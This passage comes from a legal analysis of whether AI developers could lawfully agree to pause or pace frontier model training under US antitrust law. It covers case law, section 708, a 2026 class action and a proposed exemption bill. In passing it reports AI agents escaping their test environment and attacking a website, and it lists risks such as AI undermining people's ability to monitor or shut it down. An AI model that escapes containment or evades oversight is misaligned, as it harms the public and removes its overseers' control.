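The developers would reply that the contract doesn't limit what they sell. Each could still offer its existing models to any number of customers, at any price, and could improve the software around them. They would only postpone the next generation of models. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because oil companies that agree to pump less immediately leave drivers with less gasoline, while a training halt takes nothing away from existing customers.

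But developers compete largely by improving their models, and antitrust law also covers agreements to hold back a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors of conspiring to delay pollution controls for cars. The companies settled, so no court decided whether such an agreement was illegal per se.

In a similar case in July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting it. The companies had developed systems that spray a liquid called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and they assured one another that none would clean the exhaust better than the law required. The Commission had never before punished a cartel that restricted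 only technical development, without fixing prices or dividing markets.

A training halt would closely resemble the carmakers' agreement in form, because rivals would again be agreeing not to make their products as good as they could, but its purpose would be almost the opposite. The carmakers gave up cleaner air to save themselves money and effort, whereas AI developers would give up more capable products to protect the public. The Commission also told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was lawful, including a common design for the opening through which drivers refill the tank. A similar argument could be made for common methods of testing AI models.

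### Which test would a court use?

If a court applied the per se rule, the developers could not defend the halt by arguing that it made anyone safer. Holland & Knight thought that even a compelling safety justification was unlikely to save an agreement whose only purpose was to restrict production.

The Supreme Court has applied the rule to people with admirable goals. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. Higher fees might have improved the defendants' representation, but the Court held that the boycott was illegal per se.

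The developers' best answer is that judges have almost no experience with agreements like theirs. The Court wrote in *Leegin Creative Leather Products v. PSKS* (2007) that the per se rule is appropriate only when courts know a type of restraint well enough to predict that they would nearly always condemn it. A public, temporary halt, triggered by a failed safety test and monitored by inspectors, does not look much like a cartel's secret quota.

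*Board of Regents* offers AI developers limited help. The Court declined to apply the per se rule to limits on televised college football, but only because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some rules, whereas an AI company can build a model without its rivals' cooperation. The Court still struck down the limits under the rule of reason.

A checkpoint agreement has a better chance, because courts usually judge private safety standards under the rule of reason. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), steel producers had packed a meeting of the association that wrote an electrical safety code, to keep competing plastic pipes out of the code. The Court recognized that safety standards can help competition if experts base them on objective evidence and companies with a financial interest cannot bias the process. By that reasoning, independent evaluators should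 write the AI tests. If Anthropic and OpenAI wrote them together, a smaller developer could claim they had chosen tests that only the largest companies could afford to pass.

The legality of a flat halt is harder to predict. A judge might hear the developers' evidence because the situation is so unusual, but a company's lawyer could not safely count on that.

### Can safety justify it?

Even under the rule of reason, the developers would have to deal with *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that the ban protected the public because price competition would lead to cheap work and unsafe buildings and bridges.

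The Court rejected this justification as a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Under the rule of reason, courts consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but the society was arguing that competition itself was bad. The Court added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

An AI developer that defended a halt by saying that competition forces everyone to rush would be making nearly the same argument. It could reply that clients can check an engineer's reputation, whereas most victims of an AI disaster would never have bought anything from the company responsible. Customers therefore have less reason to pay for safety, and competition is less likely to produce it. Felstead saw possible merit in treating AI as different in kind, but he doubted that courts would accept that competition is too dangerous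 for a particular industry. Unsafe bridges can also kill people who never hired the engineer, and the Court had that kind of danger in mind in 1978.

The developers could instead argue that a halt would increase output in the long run. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly behaved agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a disaster would interrupt sales of AI services, and governments might respond by banning whole classes of models. Customers who waited six months for a better model could end up with more and better AI over ten years. This argument is about how much the market produces, so it differs from the one the Court rejected in 1978.

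Whether a halt would benefit customers depends on numbers that nobody has. If a new generation of models would be worth $100 billion a year to customers, a six-month delay would cost them $50 billion. A halt that cut the risk of a $1 trillion disaster from 10 percent to 4 percent would have an expected saving of $60 billion, so it would be worthwhile. If it cut the risk only to 9 percent, the expected saving would be $10 billion and customers would be worse off. The developers would have to persuade a judge that the first estimate was right. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei does not explain how he arrived at his forecast.

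Most of the savings would also go to people outside the market for AI models. The Supreme Court has not settled whether a benefit in one market can excuse harm in another, and it has often been skeptical that it can.

The plaintiff could then argue that the developers could get the same benefit with less harm to competition by sharing safety research, giving outside evaluators access and deciding individually when to stop training. Amodei and Anthropic have partly answered this by explaining why one company's pause achieves little. But the plaintiff would point out that the companies could ask Congress for binding rules, as Amodei now does, and that obeying a legal requirement is not a conspiracy.

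Competitors outside the agreement would complicate both sides' arguments. If the French developer Mistral and the Chinese companies kept training, customers could switch to them, so the halt would harm competition less. It would also do less for safety, and Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. If nearly every capable developer joined, the safety argument would be stronger, but so would the plaintiff's claim that customers had nowhere else to go.

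### Ancillary restraints

Antitrust law is more lenient toward a restriction that serves a larger, lawful project. Courts judge such a restriction, called an ancillary restraint, under the rule of reason. In *Aya Healthcare Services v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), two agencies that supplied hospitals with traveling nurses had agreed to work together, and one promised not to recruit the other's staff. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the promise. It found the promise subordinate to the collaboration and reasonably necessary to it, because a company would hesitate to share work with a partner that might take its employees.

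Some limits on AI training could meet both conditions. Suppose the four developers set up a joint laboratory to test whether their newest models can attack computer networks. The tests take two weeks, and the results mean little if a company keeps changing its model in the meantime. A promise not to train the model during the tests would help the laboratory do its job.

A joint testing laboratory would not need its members to stop training all large models for six months, because it could test existing models while the companies trained new ones. If the developers argued that researchers need the six months to fix the problems the tests uncover, the halt would be the main purpose of the arrangement, and the laboratory would look like an addition to make it lawful. Courts look at what a restriction does for the joint project, so creating a laboratory would not by itself protect a halt.

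The doctrine would therefore cover short pauses during joint tests, and perhaps a delay in releasing a model that had just failed such a test. It would be much less likely to cover the kind of halt Anthropic described in June, in which every frontier developer stops.

### The class action

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini (Google's chatbot) sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal district court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California.

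According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs claim that the companies largely made their agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other three executives confirmed their support. The plaintiffs cite the July letter as evidence that the coordination began earlier. Their argument that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Professional Engineers*.

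The plaintiffs accept that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that it "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or any agency for regulation. The Indian Express explained their position by comparing the companies to four carmakers. Each carmaker is allowed to decide to add a safety feature before it builds a faster car, but the four are not allowed to agree that none of them will build faster cars for several years.

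The plaintiffs claim that subscribers will get less for their money if AI improves more slowly. That may be hard to prove. To win damages, they would have to show that their subscriptions are already worth less than they would have been without the agreement, but Anthropic, at least, has kept releasing models. To get a court order against future coordination, they would only have to show that a loss was likely.

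The companies' most obvious defense is that they made no agreement and only publicly supported an idea that would need the government's help. They could also argue that evaluators and safety standards do not restrict output. In the first recorded dispute, which was about procedure, SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, in which customers usually have to bring their claims one by one. The plaintiffs opposed both moves on 27 October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*).

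The judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* on 16 November. All four companies therefore remained in the proposed class action. If they ask the judge to dismiss it, the main question will probably be whether an essay and three supportive replies are enough to suggest an agreement. A ruling for the companies on that question would not settle whether an actual halt would be lawful.

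## What existing law already offers AI developers

AI developers already have several ways to lower the antitrust risk of working together on safety. Only one of them, section 708 of the Defense Production Act, could protect an agreement to stop training, and developers can't use it unless the government starts the process. The government could also order each company to stop training. The companies would then need no agreement with one another, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act would have little to apply to.

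| Route | Safety collaboration | Pacing agreement | Training halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Covers joint research and testing | Mostly outside the Act | Outside the Act |
| Business review letter | Developers could probably get one | Doubtful | Very unlikely |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Covers information about cyber threats | No | No |
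| Section 708 | Possible, if the government approves | Possible, if the government approves | Possible, but hardest to justify |
| Government order to each company | Rarely needed | No agreement needed | No agreement needed |

### Joint research

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. Any two or more companies can use it without asking permission. Courts must judge a venture that fits the Act's definition under the rule of reason, even if a plaintiff claims it is illegal per se. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a plaintiff who wins can collect only actual losses, interest and legal costs, instead of triple damages.

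Customers, states and both agencies can still sue a venture that the Act covers, and a court can still order it to stop. The lower damages apply only to conduct that the notice describes, so a vague or incomplete notice gives less protection.

The joint laboratory that tests models for their ability to attack computer networks would fit the Act well, because the definition of a venture includes experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. But the definition excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research and development, unless the restriction is needed to stop members from misusing one another's confidential information. Training a new model is research and development, so an agreement to halt training is almost exactly what Congress excluded. Developers could more easily defend a two-week freeze on a model inside the laboratory, because the freeze would be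 part of the laboratory's own work.

The Act also excludes exchanges of information about costs, prices and marketing that the venture doesn't reasonably need. Four developers could compare test results under the Act, but they would have trouble justifying a discussion of launch dates.

### Letters and guidelines

A company that is unsure whether a plan would violate antitrust law can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes the plan in writing and submits the relevant documents, and the department says whether it currently intends to sue or declines to say. The procedure covers only proposed conduct, so a company must ask before it starts. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions.

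The Justice Department can change its mind after sending a letter, although its rules state that it has never brought criminal charges against a company that disclosed everything when requesting one. A letter doesn't bind the FTC, the states or private plaintiffs. The subscribers who sued four AI developers in September 2026 could have sued even if the department had approved everything the companies did.

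The department can issue these letters quickly. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, it took less than a week to clear a plan by five medical distributors to work with the government on getting protective equipment to hospitals. That July it cleared six drug companies to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments. Both plans were easy to approve because they were meant to increase supply, whereas AI developers proposing a training halt would be asking the department to approve a cut in development.

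In 2000, the antitrust agencies also issued general guidelines on collaborations among competitors. Under the guidelines' "safety zone", the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into what should replace them.

In September, Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general who also heads the Antitrust Division, said that the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety. He promised that any leading AI laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", according to lawyers writing on Mondaq. Unless the agencies have published guidance since then, nothing has replaced the old guidelines.

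New guidance would probably help safety collaboration most. The lawyers expected talks about model capabilities, release dates and investment in training to remain much riskier under antitrust law. They also pointed out that guidance can only describe how an agency will use its discretion. A judge in a private case might find it persuasive but could ignore it, and an agency can't create an exemption that Congress hasn't passed.

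### Sharing information about cyberattacks

In April 2014 the two agencies said in a joint statement that companies were unlikely to have antitrust trouble if they shared technical information about cyberattacks, such as malware signatures, and did not share prices or business plans.

Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies exchange cyber threat information and help one another prevent or investigate attacks without violating the antitrust laws. Because this is an exemption rather than a defense, a company has much less to prove than an oil company using Section 252. The Act does not permit price fixing, boycotts, market division or exchanges of information about "future competitive planning".

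After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could have relied on the Act to tell Google how its agents got out of their test environment and which methods they used against the website. The Act would not have covered OpenAI telling Google that it would postpone its next model. It probably also doesn't cover test results on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because those results don't involve a threat to a computer system.

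The exemption was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, moved the date to 11 December. The draft was part of a spending law that Congress passed on 1 September, so the exemption probably lasts until 11 December.

### How an agreement under section 708 starts

Section 708 comes closest to Section 252, and it is not limited to one industry. The government used an earlier version of it for the first oil agreement in 1975, before Congress moved the IEA's work to EPCA.

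The President must first find, under the U.S. Code, that the country may face a "direct threat to the national defense" or to the programs that prepare for it. The President can delegate this job to Senate-confirmed officials. A 2012 executive order did so for every department with other powers under the Act, according to *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a report for Congress. Those departments include Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, so any of these could sponsor an AI agreement.

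The sponsor must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before it speaks to anyone in the industry, and it needs the Attorney General's approval to begin. It then chairs the meetings at which the companies and officials write the agreement. Both antitrust agencies take part, the Federal Register carries a notice at least seven days before each meeting, and someone must keep a word-for-word transcript. Outsiders can attend unless the sponsor closes the meeting for a reason the law allows, such as protecting trade secrets or classified information.

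Before the agreement takes effect, the sponsor must also certify in writing that it is necessary and send a copy to Congress, and the Attorney General must find that its purpose could not be achieved without an agreement and that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve it. That finding appears in the Federal Register. The law sets no waiting period for congressional review and no deadline for the Attorney General.

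A sponsor can start without the ten-day consultation only if an event has damaged or destroyed critical infrastructure and the President personally determines that the particular agreement is necessary. The sponsor still needs the Attorney General's finding. An AI attack that shut down part of the power grid would probably qualify, but the exception would not help developers who wanted to halt training before such damage occurred.

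### What the section 708 defense protects

Companies that follow the rules and the agreement's terms get a defense against civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state law. It differs from the oil companies' defense in several ways:

| | Section 252 | Section 708 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | IEA emergency work | Any national defense purpose |
| Who can use it | Petroleum businesses | Any person |
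| Government's role | A federal monitor at every meeting | Must authorize and "actively supervise" the agreement |
| What defeats it | Purpose of injuring competition | Purpose of violating the antitrust laws |
| Lifetime of an agreement | No fixed term | Five years, renewable |

Because "any person" can use the defense, it would clearly cover an engineer facing personal charges and an outside evaluator who ran the safety tests. Either might have trouble claiming the defense in Section 252 because of its wording.

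The supervision requirement is the biggest danger for companies. Congress added it in 1991, and its wording resembles a phrase the Supreme Court uses for industries under state regulation. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), the Court held that state officials must actually review what the companies do, not merely have the power to. If a court read section 708 the same way, an AI developer could lose the defense because a federal official had failed to supervise. The oil companies' agreement has a clause protecting them when an official fails to act, but a clause in an AI agreement probably could not override the statute's supervision requirement.

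The 1991 law also removed the "good faith" test that the Justice Department had opposed in 1975. The company now has to prove that it acted under the agreement, and the plaintiff has to prove that it did so in order to violate the antitrust laws. In an AI case, a plaintiff would need evidence such as an email in which an executive called the safety agreement a convenient way to hold back a rival.

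Section 708 also protects confidential data better than Section 252 does. It lets officials withhold confidential commercial information as well as trade secrets, which would matter to companies handing over details of their training runs. Anyone who thinks the government is withholding too much can ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to order the information released.

A separate defense covers breach of contract if action taken "during an emergency" to carry out the agreement was the main cause of the breach. A developer that had promised a customer a new model by March could use it if an approved halt made delivery impossible, but would still have to limit the customer's losses as far as it could. The section does not define "emergency", and a halt meant to prevent a disaster might not count as action taken during one.

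Either the Attorney General or the sponsor can end or change an agreement at any time, after consulting the other and the FTC. The companies then immediately lose the defense for any later actions. Like section 252, section 708 gives no protection in foreign courts.

### What happened in the pandemic

President Trump delegated his section 708 powers for COVID-19 to the Health and Homeland Security secretaries on 27 March 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of Homeland Security, ran the process. Its agreement with makers and distributors of medical supplies took effect on 17 August, nearly five months later. The first plan of action, for protective equipment, followed in December.

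The business review letters of that spring mattered because the companies could not wait that long. AI developers might face the same delay. A five-month approval would use up much of the 6 to 12 months within which Amodei feared a disaster.

FEMA also acknowledged that it may have lacked enough properly trained staff to manage its powers under the Act, which possibly added to confusion among agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). An agency supervising an AI agreement would need people who could tell from a data center's records whether a company was training a large model, which is harder than counting masks and ventilators.

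Neenan and Nicastro found only two agreements in place in October 2023, both with ship owners who had agreed to make vessels available to the Defense Department in a crisis. So the pandemic agreement had apparently ended before its five years were up, unless they overlooked it. In May 2025 President Trump told the Energy Department to seek such agreements with nuclear companies so that they could buy reactor fuel together.

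### Could section 708 cover AI?

The Act's definition of "national defense" does not mention AI, but it is broad. It includes military production, homeland security, "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", and directly related activities. Homeland security means preventing terrorist attacks and reducing the country's vulnerability to them.

How well an AI agreement would fit depends on the danger it addresses. Developers who stopped training because their models could break into power companies' networks could cite critical infrastructure, and developers worried that a model might help terrorists make a biological weapon could cite homeland security. Anthropic's worry about recursive self-improvement is harder to fit. The government would have to argue that self-improving systems would threaten infrastructure or the armed forces, which is plausible but much less direct.

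The better reading of section 708 is that it allows an agreement to produce less, though a plaintiff might also object that Congress wrote the Act to help companies produce more. That objection would have been strong before 2009, when agreements had to serve preparedness programs and the expansion of production and supply. Congress then replaced those words with "to help provide for the national defense", which has no such limit. The pandemic agreement and the shipping agreements all aimed to provide more of something, and the section's heading still refers to "expansion of production capacity and supply". But courts generally don't let a heading override the text.

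The Attorney General's finding would be harder to get. Opponents of a halt could argue that binding rules would make an agreement unnecessary, and the Attorney General would have to explain why they would not, perhaps because Congress had failed to act in time. A narrower agreement would be easier to approve. To approve a six-month stop for everyone, the government would have to show that checkpoints, which restrict competition less, were not enough.

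Finally, the defense covers only agreements "initiated by the President", so developers who negotiated a halt among themselves and then sought government approval would have no protection for the negotiations. Each company could still separately ask a department to begin the process. Section 708 does not protect the chief executives' public exchange of September 2026, because no official had started it.

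### Is section 708 in force?

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Those provisions lapsed for several weeks in October and November 2025, and Congress has since extended them more than once. The Senate committee's August draft proposed extending them to 11 December 2026, and President Trump signed the final law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

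Section 708 does not depend on these extensions. The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* lists it among the few sections that do not expire, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) confirms this. FEMA's 1981 rules for making agreements were still in effect when Neenan and Nicastro wrote.

If Congress let the rest of the Act lapse, the President could still make agreements for the national defense, but the Act's broad definition of "national defense" might be gone, because it is in a section that expires. A plaintiff could then argue for the ordinary, mostly military meaning. That would hurt an AI agreement more than an agreement about tankers for the Navy.

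### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including all four defendants in the class action, signed a White House accord on AI. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and create a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

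These terms don't appear to include any antitrust protection, and the President could not have granted it by signing. Since *Socony-Vacuum* in 1940, companies have been able to get immunity only through a procedure that Congress created. To bring the accord under section 708, the government would need the finding, the open meetings, the Attorney General's written approval and the continuing supervision.

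The companies may not need antitrust protection for their commitments. Hiring an auditor doesn't limit how many models a company trains or when it releases them. The risk would come later, if the companies used their shared commitments as an opportunity to agree on how fast each should develop its models.

### If the government orders a halt

A government order to stop training would avoid the question of agreement. If Congress gave the Secretary of Commerce the power to stop large training runs, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI each received an order on the same morning, all four would stop without having agreed to anything. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), when landlords claimed that a rent control law was a price-fixing conspiracy. It held that a restraint the government imposes by itself does not become an agreement just because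 people have to obey it.

The government must make the decision itself, though. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), state law required wine wholesalers to charge prices that the producers had set, and the Supreme Court struck the scheme down. If an order required AI developers to halt training whenever a majority of them voted to, a plaintiff could argue that the companies had made the decision and the government had only enforced it. Unlike a state law, a federal law could override the Sherman Act, but courts are reluctant to find that Congress did this unless it did so clearly.

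Probably no official now has the power to order a halt. The Defense Production Act lets the President allocate scarce materials and require companies to accept government contracts and put them first. The government could perhaps try to allocate AI chips away from training, but it would have to find that they were scarce, critical to national defense and unavailable in any less disruptive way. The Act does not expressly let the government forbid a company to train a model on chips it already owns.

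If the government issued an order under the Act, section 707 would protect companies from damages and penalties for obeying it, even if a court later found the order invalid. But under section 708, nothing else in the Act creates an antitrust defense. A company that stopped training because of the order, without coordinating with others, would be safe from antitrust claims because it would have made no agreement. If the order required companies to work out the details together, they would need an approved agreement under section 708 to cover those talks.

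Planning an order in advance carries its own risk, but companies may lobby together for almost any law, including one that would hurt competition. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), after railroads had campaigned together for laws against their rivals in trucking. The four developers could therefore jointly ask Congress to halt training.

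Developers could not lawfully agree to halt training while they waited for Congress to act. In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers* (1990), the Supreme Court condemned a boycott by Washington lawyers who had refused cases to pressure the city government, because the lawyers had restrained trade themselves to apply that pressure. Developers would run a similar risk if they showed one another their training schedules while drafting a proposed government order, or agreed to stop at a lower limit than the order set. It would be safer for each company to give its figures to the government separately and let officials write the order.

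## The dispute over a new exemption for AI developers

Existing law would protect a training halt only through a government-sponsored agreement under section 708, and no official seems to have started one. In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for something more. Since then, officials, rivals and lawyers have argued over whether AI developers need a new antitrust exemption, often with different conduct in mind. Supporters tend to describe engineers who can't get permission to call a competitor about a security flaw, while critics tend to describe rivals who agree to slow down.

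### What Amodei asked for

Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", The Indian Express reported. He argued that companies should work together voluntarily on standards without waiting for legislation, because laws take time and AI is moving quickly (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

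"Waiver" could mean a promise by the Justice Department not to sue, a section 708 agreement, or an exemption passed by Congress. Only the last two would protect the companies from private suits.

The sentence also covers only conversations, although the same step of Amodei's plan included limits on the speed of AI progress. By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

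Subscribers who sued four developers on 18 September are already using the request against them in court, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They argue that Amodei's mention of a waiver shows the companies understood they were coordinating, and that Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption proves intent. They also cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

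Asking whether a plan is lawful is not strong evidence of a conspiracy, because careful companies often do so. But other companies' lawyers may now advise them not to ask in public.

### The argument that uncertainty deters cooperation

Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, made a detailed case for new protection a year before Amodei's essay. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists seven ways developers could cooperate on safety, including joint testing, reports of near misses, shared computing power and agreed pauses. He thinks the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies even from cooperation with clear benefits.

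Suppose a company's call to a rival about a security flaw has a 1 percent chance of leading to a lawsuit that costs the company $2 billion. The expected cost is $20 million, and most of the benefit of the call goes to the rival and the public, so the company's lawyer will probably say no.

Felstead also found a possible antitrust problem in OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. OpenAI could legally stop competing on its own. But the other project would have to accept its help, so carrying out the promise might involve an agreement to restrict output.

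In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (March 2026), Felstead proposed several remedies. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a process that is public, temporary and open to review. It could also copy the exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. In June, writing about a coordinated pause, he added that he was not arguing for "a general dispensation from antitrust law".

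*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article in the online law and policy journal *Just Security*, argues that existing procedures suit slower projects better than urgent security warnings. A researcher who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models may need to warn the other companies before hackers exploit it. But a business review letter often takes months, and the research Act works best for ventures with formal contracts. Startups have fewer lawyers to consult, so they may not try to collaborate.

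The article's main example is distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. Chinese companies have done this to American models on a large scale, often by disguising who they are. If the same network opens 500 suspicious accounts at OpenAI and 500 at Anthropic, each company sees only half of the accounts. The two companies could catch the operation sooner by comparing account details.

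An agreement to lengthen government review would also fall between safety talks and limits on pace. A recent executive order asks developers to let the government review new models for 30 days before release. Several companies might be willing to allow 90 days, but any company that did so alone would lose two months to its rivals. If they agreed to do it together, a plaintiff could call this a joint delay.

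### How strong the evidence is

The most specific evidence comes from Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He testified that its members had been cautious in discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it ...". This is an example of companies avoiding a useful discussion, but Meserole represents companies that would benefit from an exemption.

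Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust fears as an obstacle to cooperation, in off-the-record conversations that outsiders cannot check. The Institute for Law & AI predicted in 2024 that cautious legal teams would block most contact between ordinary employees of rival companies. Anthropic has asked regulators for clearer rules. Nobody seems to have published a lawyer's memo or named a particular safety project that lawyers stopped.

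In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyberattacks because of legal advice about antitrust. The agencies had no commercial interest in saying so. AI companies' lawyers would probably give similar advice.

But antitrust fear may not be the main obstacle. Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating. In 2023 an open letter asked every developer to pause its largest training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead's own explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow, which would have been true even without antitrust law.

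Some cooperation has also happened without an exemption. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may be why they used only publicly released models, but companies also have good commercial reasons not to show rivals their unreleased models. Forum members have shared some safety information, and Lehane's account suggests that three of the largest developers could talk for weeks without legal protection.

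The September lawsuit strengthens the argument that antitrust risk deters AI developers from cooperating on safety. Private suits over AI safety had been hypothetical, but lawyers can now point to one in which the plaintiffs cite ordinary safety work as evidence of a conspiracy.

There is fairly good evidence that antitrust fear slows some exchanges, especially on distillation, but only weak evidence that it is the main obstacle to cooperation. A training halt is different because a lawyer who advised against one would be responding to a real likelihood of losing in court, which clearer guidance would not remove.

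### The Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's essay, Senators Adam Schiff (D-California) and Jim Banks (R-Indiana) introduced a bill to exempt cooperation on AI security from antitrust law. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides joined them as sponsors. The Law Reform Institute, through which the Just Security writers had developed an earlier proposal, advised the sponsors and supports the bill. Congress does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

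The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies or develops AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health
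- AI substantially weakens people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down
- AI improves itself, or helps other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above
- someone gains unauthorized access that creates such a risk or serves one of the four countries

The bill would protect companies that exchange information and assistance about these risks. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI, if the companies first sent the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the planned restriction.

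In both cases, companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. The bill's definition allows other purposes for an "insubstantial part" of what they do. Engineers from two companies who spent an hour comparing suspicious accounts and a minute talking about a conference would keep their protection for the hour. If they spent half the time on their launch plans, they would probably lose it.

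The bill calls this protection an exemption, but it works as a defense. A company that is sued would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the bill requires. Under Section 252, by contrast, the accuser has to prove the oil company's bad motive. An AI developer could therefore lose its protection over a few ambiguous emails that would not be enough to defeat an oil company's defense.

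A company that receives information must use it for security and have internal controls against other uses. The protection for sharing information does not cover price fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost data. The sponsors did not apply these exclusions to agreements to delay, perhaps because a rival could describe almost any joint delay as a boycott or a division of the market. An agreement to delay that also fixed prices would still fail the exclusive-purpose test.

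The Attorney General could ask a court to stop cooperation if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the cooperation was likely to increase the covered risks overall. The second ground would apply even to companies that had acted in good faith.

The bill takes its definition of the antitrust laws from the 2015 Cybersecurity Act. That definition includes state antitrust laws consistent with federal ones, so the bill would protect companies from many suits that agency guidance could not prevent. It would not affect European law.

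### Whether the bill would cover a training halt

The bill would cover a training halt if the companies could prove why they stopped. It lists "training" among the activities companies may delay or limit. The risks it covers include AI that improves itself, the danger that led Anthropic to raise the idea of a joint pause in June.

If Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed to train no model above a certain size for six months, they could stop training the same day they sent their notice, because the bill requires no approval and has no waiting period. The public might never see the notice, since the Justice Department would have to keep it secret and could use it only to seek a court order against the companies. The bill sets no maximum length for a halt and does not require outside monitors.

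The exclusive-purpose test would be the main difficulty. Amodei wrote in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant that no company should lose out by being careful, but a plaintiff would quote the phrase as evidence that the companies also wanted to protect their market positions. A jury would then have to decide whether that purpose was insubstantial. Amodei also wanted to give society more time to debate how to use AI, which is a reasonable goal but falls outside the six risks.

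A narrower agreement would be easier to defend than an open-ended halt to let safety research catch up. If one model failed a test for bioweapons risk, for example, the four companies could pause work on similar models until they had fixed the problem. Their notice could name a specific risk, and they could end the pause when it was gone.

The Attorney General could also ask a court to end the halt if Chinese developers kept training and caught up during the six months, arguing that the halt had increased the risks overall. The companies could try to prevent this by including Chinese developers, but they would face a definition that appears to exclude any company a foreign government directs and controls.

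Just Security calls it "highly unlikely" that companies could abuse the bill's protections. That seems optimistic for agreements on the pace of AI development. The burden of proof would discourage abuse only if someone sued, and customers may not know enough to sue over an agreement whose terms are in a confidential notice.

### The case against an exemption

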